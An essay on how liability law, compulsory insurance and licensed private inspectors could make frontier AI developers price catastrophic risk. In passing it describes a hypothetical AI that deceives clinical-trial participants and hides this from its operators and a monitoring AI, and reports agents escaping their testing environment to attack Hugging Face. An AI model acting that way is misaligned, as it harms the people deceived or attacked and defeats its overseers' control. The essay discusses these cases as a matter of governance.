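Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability can work less well than negligence when a developer cannot pay for all the harm. Suppose a $3 billion precaution would halve the chance of the $5 trillion disaster. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the developer's expected payment from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, so it saves the developer less than it costs. Under negligence, a developer that takes every precaution the court requires owes nothing, so spending the $3 billion removes the whole $5 billion expected payment. This works only if the court would recognise the precaution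 as part of reasonable care, and an industry in a hurry may not have established it as standard practice.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Weil's answer to the judgment-proof problem is to make developers pay for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. The argument runs as follows:

1. No court can collect full damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, meaning one too large for the developer or any plausible insurer to pay for.
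2. Developers will therefore count this risk only if they have to pay for it before the catastrophe happens.
3. Some smaller accidents show that a system could easily have caused a catastrophe, and the developer can afford to pay for these.
4. In such cases a court can estimate the catastrophic risk the developer took and add its expected cost to the award as punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victims' own losses.
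5. Developers that expect such awards will take the risk into account when they decide what to build and release.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its operators and a second AI system monitoring it. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives another $20 million.

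#### Whether warning cases will occur

The $2 billion award charges the developer in full only if every deployment as risky as this one ends in a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion to bring the expected payment back to $2 billion. As warning cases become rarer, the required award grows until the developer cannot pay it either. The developer in the $5 trillion example owns $500 billion and already faces $5 billion of the $50 billion in expected harm. An award no larger than what it owns can make it account for the other $45 billion only if the chance of a warning case is at least 9%.

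Weil accepts that the proposal fails where developers expect few warnings. The proposal can also give developers a reason to suppress the warnings without removing the danger. For instance, a developer might train its model never to deceive trial participants, but not fix whatever would make it deceive people when more was at stake. Weil would therefore base the size of the award on how much the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. A court would need to know a lot about a model's inner workings to judge that.

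Events in 2026 suggest that loss of control, at least, does produce warnings. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But an incident leads to damages only if somebody suffers a loss, finds out who caused it and sues. Other dangers may not cause smaller harms before a large one. For example, a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen may fail unnoticed several times and then succeed.

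#### Whether victims could prove the cause

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim must still prove that the developer's system caused the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that secrecy about testing and safety measures at many AI companies makes liability hard to establish. Even the developer may not know what its systems have done. California alleges that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face reported it.

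Tort law can make a developer pay for its own accidents, but not for the rivals' accidents it makes more likely by speeding up the race. Weil gives the example of Meta releasing a model whose design helps Chinese developers catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care and causes an accident. The victims could sue OpenAI, but no court would hold Meta responsible for pressuring it.

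#### Whether courts would award such sums

US courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which few AI victims could prove. The Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In the clinical trial, that would limit them to less than $100 million, compared with the $2 billion Weil calls for. A 2007 decision barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside it.

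Weil notes that some precedents support large multiples. In 1993, for example, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victims far more. Weil thinks state courts can drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but considers legislation more likely to succeed. Legislation could also announce the rule before the first accident, so that developers expect to pay and change their behaviour in advance. However, a statute could not remove constitutional limits.

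A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. Had the jury in Weil's example chosen 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would have fallen from $2 billion to $200 million, and there is little evidence to favour either figure. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk rests on an estimate like this, even if nobody writes it down, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, since a regulator must guess earlier and with less information. But a regulator can revise a bad rule, whereas under liability a developer has to predict a future jury's estimate when deciding whether to release a model.

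### Making rivals share the bill

Another response to the judgment-proof problem is to make other developers pay what the responsible one can't. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes this for catastrophes caused by a frontier developer, with each of the other frontier developers paying a share based on how risky it is. A formula would estimate that risk from the developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman borrows the idea from state guaranty associations in the United States, which collect money from surviving insurers to pay a failed insurer's customers.

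The table shows who would pay if five developers were worth $500 billion each and one of them caused a disaster. The smallest loss is about what Hurricane Katrina cost, and the largest is an estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States. Friedman cites both figures.

| Harm | Responsible developer pays | Other four pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | $125 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
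| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $500 billion | Nothing |
| $5 trillion | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| $16 trillion | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $13.5 trillion |

Sharing therefore raises the largest payable loss fivefold, which is still far below the cost of a severe pandemic. When a reader suggested making everyone involved in an accident jointly liable, Weil estimated that this would raise the limit less than tenfold. Sharing also does nothing about a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

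#### Why rivals would monitor one another

The responsible developer's own loss is no larger than before, so the extra pressure has to come from its rivals. In the earlier example of a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, each of the other four developers now has an expected loss of $5 billion from a system it didn't build. The five developers' combined expected loss is $25 billion, so the group would now gain by paying for the $20 billion precaution that the first developer refused.

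Friedman expects developers in this position to share safety tools, agree on safety practices and pay for outside audits of one another. They might also form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete for clients. The mutual could offer more cover to members that took more precautions. All this would discourage racing, because a developer that cut corners to get ahead would impose a cost on all the others, giving them a reason to stop it.

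The four developers would still have to agree on who pays. None would spend $20 billion alone to avoid a $5 billion loss, and each would prefer that the others pay. They would also need access to a competitor's laboratory, because its most dangerous models may be unreleased.

Sharing losses usually creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the developer responsible for the harm use up everything it owns before its rivals pay anything, so it has as much reason to be careful as it does now. Friedman also considers having rivals lend money to rescue a developer that is close to an important safety discovery, but knowing a rescue was possible would weaken that developer's incentive to take care.

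#### Collusion, careful firms and newcomers

Competition law normally discourages agreements between rivals. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Developers could misuse the exemption to delay cheaper products or keep prices high. Regulators would struggle to tell this misuse from genuine safety agreements, since agreeing to release models more slowly could both improve safety and raise profits.

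Developers could also collude against victims. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts finding somebody liable. Today, when a developer loses a lawsuit, its rivals suffer little. Under shared liability they might owe hundreds of billions of dollars, so they would have reason to pay for the developer's defence, supply friendly experts and keep quiet about what their monitoring had found. A law creating the scheme could require developers to report serious risks to the government, and could protect employees who report them.

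A careful developer could go bankrupt because of a competitor's recklessness. Friedman's formula is meant to reduce the careful developer's share, but computing power, model size and revenue reflect a developer's size much more than its care. Two companies of equal size would owe the same amount even if one spent ten times as much on safety. Audits could correct this if auditors could measure safety reliably. State guaranty associations usually protect healthy insurers by capping each year's contribution at a small percentage of their premiums. A similar cap would protect careful developers, but it would leave much less money for victims and weaken the pressure on developers to monitor each other.

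The effect on newcomers depends on how large a developer must be before it has to join the scheme. A company worth $5 billion with a 1% share of a $2 trillion shortfall would owe $20 billion, four times its value. Investors would demand a higher return for that risk, or would keep the company just below the size at which it had to join. Exempting small developers would make entry easier, but it would also favor firms that contribute nothing to the pool and that rivals have no reason to watch. Developers in countries where US courts cannot collect would have the same advantage. If the scheme deterred newcomers, it might calm the race by limiting the number of developers, but it would also protect the incumbents from competition.

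### The law in late 2026

Most lawsuits against AI developers so far concern harm to users. Ramakrishnan lists suits over suicides and one killing that followed conversations with chatbots. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five such cases. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could launch a model a day before Google's. If a court accepts this allegation, the case will provide unusually direct evidence that competition reduced safety work. Liability works best in cases like these, because the victims are identifiable and the developers can afford to pay.

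State governments have begun to sue as well. Florida accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT.

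California's suit, filed on November 16, comes closer to Weil's idea of a warning case because it concerns danger to outsiders. In July, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that, in earlier weeks, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

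The state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large. It wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. Weil's punitive damages would depend on the size of the catastrophe that OpenAI risked. Forfeited profits depend on what it gained, so taking them could reduce the reward for racing but would undercharge a developer that took an enormous risk for a small profit. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That argument can help a defendant where courts judge care by the industry's usual practice, but it would not be a defence under strict liability.

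New statutes have made smaller changes. A 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue developers under principles from product liability, the law on defective goods. State courts have not clearly settled whether software counts as a product. Even if it does, product liability would leave out many accidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, that involve models a developer uses only internally.

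The European Union has abandoned its main proposal for AI liability. The AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A revised product liability directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim, for injury, damage to private property or loss of data, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

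Other proposals would shield developers from liability. In 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect developers from many claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, provided the developers publish technical information about it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would protect certified developers from claims over customers' misuse. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that only specific applications should create liability, not the general models they are built on. Ramakrishnan rejects complete immunity for misuse, but thinks courts should sometimes limit negligence claims to preserve the benefits that AI brings to others.

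The history of vaccines offers some support for a liability shield. In 1986 Congress protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits. Vaccine research then flourished and several new vaccines reached the market, according to legal scholarship that Ramakrishnan cites. But vaccine makers must satisfy a regulator that a product is safe before they can sell it, and a tax on each dose funds compensation for people injured by vaccines. If an AI developer had a shield without either of these conditions, it would have less reason to prevent accidents, and its victims would have no other source of compensation.

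## Compulsory insurance against catastrophe

A law requiring developers to insure against disasters would make them pay in advance for part of the harm they might cause. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $2 billion in harm, and an $8 million precaution would halve the risk. The precaution would prevent $10 million of expected harm. But the start-up can't lose more than it is worth, so the precaution would save it only $5 million, and it refuses. If it had to carry $2 billion of insurance, it would pay a premium of at least $20 million a year. An insurer that could verify the precaution would cut the premium by about $10 million, which is more than the precaution costs.

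Insurance can also make a developer less careful. If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the start-up does, the precaution saves the start-up nothing, whereas without insurance it would save $5 million. Compulsory insurance improves safety only if insurers can observe risk well enough to overcome this moral hazard.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, points out that insurance also depends on liability. A liability policy pays only what the developer legally owes. If courts would never hold the developer responsible, the insurer would expect no claims and have no reason to care how the developer behaved.

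### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer can charge riskier customers higher premiums and leave each customer to pay the first part of any loss. It can inspect the customer, require precautions, and refuse to insure a firm that won't take them. It can also reject a claim if the customer broke the terms of the policy. Some insurers have also tried to make a whole industry safer. American car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory, and fire insurers founded the association that still drafts many American fire codes.

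Insurers sometimes pay for safety work that none of their customers would fund. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. Its owner ignores the benefit to the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street takes it into account. Similarly, a $50 million research project that saved each of five AI developers $15 million in expected claims would be a bad investment for any one of them, but an insurer covering all five would save $75 million.

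The record of insurers as regulators is mixed. Trout cites one study in which American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, but another that found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. Insurers that cover company directors often do little to prevent misconduct, and some that cover employers against discrimination claims have concentrated on teaching employers how to avoid lawsuits. Studies of pollution are more encouraging for AI. Insurance seems to do little good, and sometimes harm, when leaks are small and frequent, but it appears to reduce rare, very costly accidents such as oil spills. Insurers have more reason to investigate when a single claim could cause them a large loss. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention.

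### Trout's two designs

To judge a proposed insurance requirement, Trout first asks how far firms' incentives to take care fall short without insurance, since insurers can't improve on incentives that already work. Trout then asks whether insurers would have the means and the motive to correct the shortfall.

Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for judgment-proof firms, those that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Trout estimates that insurers could cover one AI company for at most about $20 billion. That would help with start-ups, but it would add little to what Alphabet or Microsoft could already pay. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion in harm could pay 10% of the damages without insurance and 10.4% with it.

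Trout expects larger gains from correcting other problems, including the race for market share, underfunded safety research and overconfident founders. The developer that most underestimates a danger is likely to release a dangerous system first. An insurer is better placed to judge the danger because it has to pay if its customer causes a disaster and gets no share of the profits if the customer wins the race.

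Trout then compares two ways of writing the law.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including many small accidents | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
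| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude many risks | Insurers can't exclude the named catastrophes |
| Insurers owned by the insured firm | Allowed | Barred |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would charge too little as they competed for a new market, and would wait to learn from claims how large the risks were. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurance companies they own. A captive meets the legal requirement, but it gives nobody outside the developer a reason to check the developer's safety.

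The narrow mandate would force somebody to study catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happened, but it would be expensive. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they would charge about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. A $300 million policy would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects that insurers would not offer cover much above $500 million, so a $2 billion requirement would halt frontier development unless somebody created a new insurer.

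Trout wants legislators to use this shortage to encourage developers to set up their own mutual insurer. If the developers failed to agree, legislators would make existing insurers form a joint pool. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, argues that a mandate keeps premiums down by stopping the safest developers from opting out and leaving insurers with the riskiest ones.

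Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), did not fund the research. AIUC could gain from laws that increase demand for AI insurance, but Trout's preferred mandate would probably have a mutual or a pool provide the compulsory insurance rather than competing firms.

The premium alone would hardly slow the race. Even at a rate of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 1.5% of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2025. An insurer would have more influence through the conditions it set and its power to refuse cover, because a developer could not legally operate without it. If there were only one insurer, this would be close to a private licensing system.

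Even the narrow mandate gives the insurer too small a stake in the worst disasters. The developer in the discussion of liability has a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. An insurer that owes at most $2 billion expects to lose $20 million, so it would not pay for a precaution costing $20 billion, although society would gain from it. Trout replies that a $2 billion claim could bankrupt a specialized insurer, which gives it reason to be more careful than its expected loss alone would justify. He also expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of larger ones. That seems likely for systems that escape their developers' control, but less likely for a danger that produces no smaller disasters first.

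### One insurer for the whole industry

A mutual insurer could give the developers that own it a direct reason to restrain one another. Suppose five equal developers own a mutual, and one plans a release that would raise the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim by one percentage point. The mutual's expected claims would rise by $20 million a year. If the owners split that cost equally, the other four would together pay $16 million a year for a release that helps only their competitor. They would want the mutual to charge that developer the full $20 million, require more testing or refuse to cover the release.

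Friedman's proposal for shared liability relies on a similar incentive, but rivals would pay only after a disaster. Trout doubts that this is enough, because American nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement. Since 1975 the law has required them to contribute to one another's losses after a major accident, but they formed a mutual insurer and began paying premiums in advance only after Three Mile Island. The accident itself may explain this change better than the timing of the payments does.

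A mutual would also have better access to expertise than an ordinary insurer, since most people who understand frontier models work for the developers. Trout suggests that developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators have done in their own industry. The members could pay jointly for safety research without worrying that rivals would copy it, and the law could protect their safety agreements from competition lawsuits.

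The same arrangement could protect developers from pressure to improve. Under a negligence rule, if one member adopts a better monitoring method, the others may look careless by comparison, and the mutual may have to pay more claims. The mutual could therefore save money by discouraging the new method. Trout points out that strict liability would remove this motive.

A mutual might also keep out competitors. If the law requires insurance and the incumbents own the only insurer, they could charge a newcomer a prohibitive premium and claim that its risk justifies the price. A regulator would find this claim hard to disprove, because nobody can measure the newcomer's risk well. Incumbents could also agree on lax conditions for coverage if they all wanted to move fast. A pool run by outside insurers would have less reason to do either, but Trout expects it to charge more than a mutual and spend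 less on preventing accidents.

### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which no insurer would provide. Congress resolved this with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance, placed liability for accidents on them, and capped that liability. The government promised to cover losses above the private insurance, up to the cap. Insurers responded by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, so that no single company would bear a huge claim.

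The pool employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adds a surcharge to the premium based on what they find. The resulting ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index compiled by the industry's own inspectors at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. This suggests that the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, but it doesn't establish that the surcharges made any plant safer.

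Insurers also seem to have estimated the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, those rates mean an accident every four years and every 200 years, respectively. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers had very few past accidents to learn from, as does anyone trying to insure frontier AI.

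However, the pool was already insuring and inspecting plants when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Operators then created a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, alongside the Institute. The mutual insures only members of the Institute, and the Institute's inspections affect their premiums. Trout regards this arrangement as the most successful part of the system, and as evidence that mutuals prevent accidents better than investor-owned insurers.

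The nuclear mutual is a weaker guide to AI than it looks, for two reasons. First, it mainly insures its members' own plants and lost output, whereas an AI mutual would have to pay for harm to third parties. Second, American utilities at the time mostly sold power in separate territories, so they could help one another without losing customers, while AI developers would be asking their closest competitors to inspect their unreleased models.

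The cap on liability kept insurance affordable, but it left the public to bear the largest losses. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little to weaken AI developers' incentives to be careful, because they would run out of useful precautions before the cap mattered. That is hard to know, because nobody has seen the worst accidents AI could cause. Private nuclear cover has also grown little with experience. After adjusting for inflation, the insurance pool's maximum is not substantially higher than in 1957, even though the business has been profitable.

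CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by a Washington think tank, adds that reactors are few, have known locations and are overseen by one regulator. A flaw in a popular AI model, by contrast, could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a strong objection to copying nuclear insurance for everyone who uses AI, but a weaker one to Trout's mandate, which would cover only the few companies that build the models.

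### Whether insurers can judge AI risk

The case against relying on insurers draws on their experience with cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do much to regulate AI. According to CSIS, they found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on improving their customers' security. Insurers asked shallow questions, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance further attacks. Trout notes that Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about security failures to protect customers from lawsuits. They expect individual AI companies to be even harder to assess, because the technology is new and changes quickly.

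Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall. Two large attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, but insurers still paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims, below the usual target of 40% to 60%. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and then returned to normal.

This answers only part of the objection. An insurer can make money by charging careful and careless customers the same premium, as long as the average is right. But then no customer saves anything by becoming safer. Trout accepts that the overall figures reveal little about how well insurers price individual companies, and that exclusions for catastrophes helped keep cyber insurance profitable.

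Trout argues more convincingly that insurers can require a precaution even when they can't calculate what it is worth. Many cyber insurers will cover only companies that use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with making this precaution standard. An AI insurer could similarly require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. However, multi-factor authentication is well understood and easy for an outsider to check, while no comparable test yet shows that a frontier model will stay under control.

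Insurers could also base premiums on things they can measure, such as how widely a developer deploys its models. This would make rapid expansion more expensive, though it would not reward a developer for being careful. Even a crude premium like this might help if, as Trout thinks, competition pushes developers to deploy too quickly as well as too carelessly.

The greatest danger for insurers is a risk they haven't thought of. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards many excluded terrorism, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Life insurers, who had planned for pandemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, but many insurers that covered businesses for lost income did not. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger much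 better once it has been named, and suggests that a mandate could also require them to search for new dangers.

Insurers may not be able to examine the most dangerous AI systems. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model can find flaws in software. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that limits like this leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk." An insurance mandate would have to give insurers a right to inspect unreleased models.

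### The market in 2026

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common and don't mention it, so they probably cover many of the losses it causes. Insurers are now trying to remove that cover. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups applied to state regulators to use AI exclusions, and regulators approved over 80% of requests, according to CSIS. Insurers with approval don't have to use the exclusions, and AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to do so after obtaining permission.

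Some exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to reject claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover just for being accused of using AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty," as Saini reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Lucas reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

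A small market sells insurance specifically for AI:

- **Munich Re** pays if a model's accuracy falls below a level agreed in advance.
- **Armilla** covers losses from false or poor output, up to $25 million per customer.
- **AIUC** offers up to $50 million, and requires customers to meet its safety standard and pass outside tests every quarter.

AIUC's policies come closest to regulation by insurance, but they are far too small for the catastrophes that Trout wants to cover.

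Frontier developers have found only a little more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case, and is paying from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure), which Trout would not accept as compulsory insurance.

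Insurers offer so little partly because many AI losses could arrive together. If 1,000 customers each have a separate 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year, the insurer can expect about ten claims, totaling $100 million, and will almost never see more than 20. If the customers all rely on one model whose failure would hurt them all, the average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer usually pays nothing and has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

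Exclusions may slow the spread of AI by making it riskier for businesses to use. This is the main concern of the CSIS study, which was sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI. A blanket exclusion also does nothing to make developers safer, because it applies to careful and careless ones alike. China is using insurance to speed adoption, and in March 2026 four government bodies there named AI as a priority for specialized cover. Such insurance could encourage racing if insurers charge little and require little of their customers.

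The retreat may be temporary. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted." They point out that policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialized market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. But that market took about 20 years to mature, and most cyber policies still limit or exclude catastrophes.

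### Where larger cover could come from

Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that AI developers issue them. A developer that wanted $500 million of cover would set up a separate company to sell the bond. That company would hold the investors' $500 million in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a regular fee, much like a premium. Investors would get their money back when the bond matured unless the disaster had occurred, in which case the money would go toward the losses. The article also suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence.

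The money from a bond would be available immediately after a disaster, even if the developer had gone bankrupt. If investors demanded a higher fee from developers they considered dangerous, developers would also have a financial reason to be safer. But investors who each held a small part of a bond would have little reason to pay for inspections, so they would have to judge a developer's safety mostly from public information.

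The bond would also need an exact definition of the disaster. After the NotPetya attack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to $1.4 billion of losses, and they settled only in 2024. Defining an AI catastrophe could be even harder, since people may disagree about whether a model, its user or an unrelated fault caused it.

Governments could cover losses that are too large for private investors. Trout (2024) proposes requiring developers that train models above a certain size to buy cover from the government, at a premium based on each developer's risk. The government would deal with developers directly, rather than through insurers, so that it could control their incentives. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI instead sketches an arrangement in which private cover would pay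 roughly the first $500 million of losses and an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions. CSIS recommends preparing a government guarantee for losses above that.

If taxpayers provide the guarantee free, developers keep the gains from racing while the public takes on more of the possible losses. The July report warns that the American guarantee for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard. A flat charge would not solve this. For example, the fund that pays for American oil spills gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one.

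### Bills in 2026

Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, following the example of nuclear power. The main American bills on private oversight do not require insurance. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organizations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has created a voluntary pilot in which certification by such an organization would help a company in court.

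AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should not choose and pay the organizations that judge them. An insurer is also paid by the developer, but it loses money if it approves a dangerous system. A law requiring as much cover as Trout recommends would make frontier developers buy more than six times what OpenAI reportedly has, so for now legislators would also have to help create the insurer.

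## Competing private safety inspectors

Some proposals would create companies whose whole business is checking AI developers, unlike insurers, who would check them to protect their own money. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private inspectors, and every developer must hire one. The inspectors compete for customers by finding cheaper or less disruptive ways to meet the targets. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this for AI in December 2019. Clark now works at Anthropic, which the inspectors would check.

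### How a regulatory market would work

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, start from the gap in resources between technology companies and government. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Public agencies also struggle to hire engineers. Clark and Hadfield expect a guaranteed market for inspection to attract investors and technical staff. A safety team at OpenAI, for instance, could leave to start a company and sell its methods to the whole industry.

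The government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. An inspector would earn a licence by showing that its methods achieve that outcome. Developers would have to hire a licensed inspector, but they could choose which one and switch later. The inspector would set technical requirements for its customers, monitor them and fine those that broke its rules. The government would audit the inspectors and could revoke the licence of any whose customers missed the target. In principle, developers would gain nothing by looking for a lax inspector, because every licensed inspector would have to deliver the required level of safety.

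Clark and Hadfield's main example is commercial drones. Image-recognition software can fail when an attacker slightly alters an image. In one demonstration, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, and a model labeled it a gibbon with almost total confidence. A government agency could set a limit on how often such attacks may succeed against drones. Inspectors might then help manufacturers train their models on altered images and test the models with secret attacks that manufacturers couldn't prepare for. This kind of training is expensive and can make drones perform worse, so an inspector that achieved the same protection at lower cost or with less loss of performance would win customers. To keep switching easy, the agency could require inspectors to give a departing customer's test results to its next inspector.

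*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) applies the idea to frontier models that might help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would require every frontier developer to have a contract by a set date with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts would license companies whose testing gave "high confidence" that a model did not add to terrorists' abilities. The panel would rely on its own judgment at first and develop more specific measures with experience.

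The 2026 version also argues more strongly against leaving the details to industry standards bodies. One international standard, for example, tells a company to set objectives such as fairness but lets it decide what they mean. Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should make such choices, and private inspectors should only work out how to implement them.

In the drone example, a government agency can count successful attacks on drones and see whether one inspector's customers suffer more of them. The panel in the bioweapon example would have to judge an inspector's methods instead, because no one can count the biological attacks that the inspector prevented. But a large part of the reason for using private inspectors was that technical methods are hard to judge. The market could still bring more people and money into testing, though Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would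 need more technical experts of their own to oversee it.

### Inspection in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball's proposal would make inspection voluntary. A developer that met a private body's safety standard would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, but would remain liable for its own accidents, such as a model escaping from a test and defrauding people. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that turned the proposal into model legislation.

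Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. People who lose money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because a supplier can't answer for every possible misuse of a technology with so many uses. Ball also argues that lawsuits are a poor way to write safety standards, because judges and juries without technical training would set the first rules for frontier AI in whichever cases happened to reach them. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money US courts award in injury cases. The federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85%.

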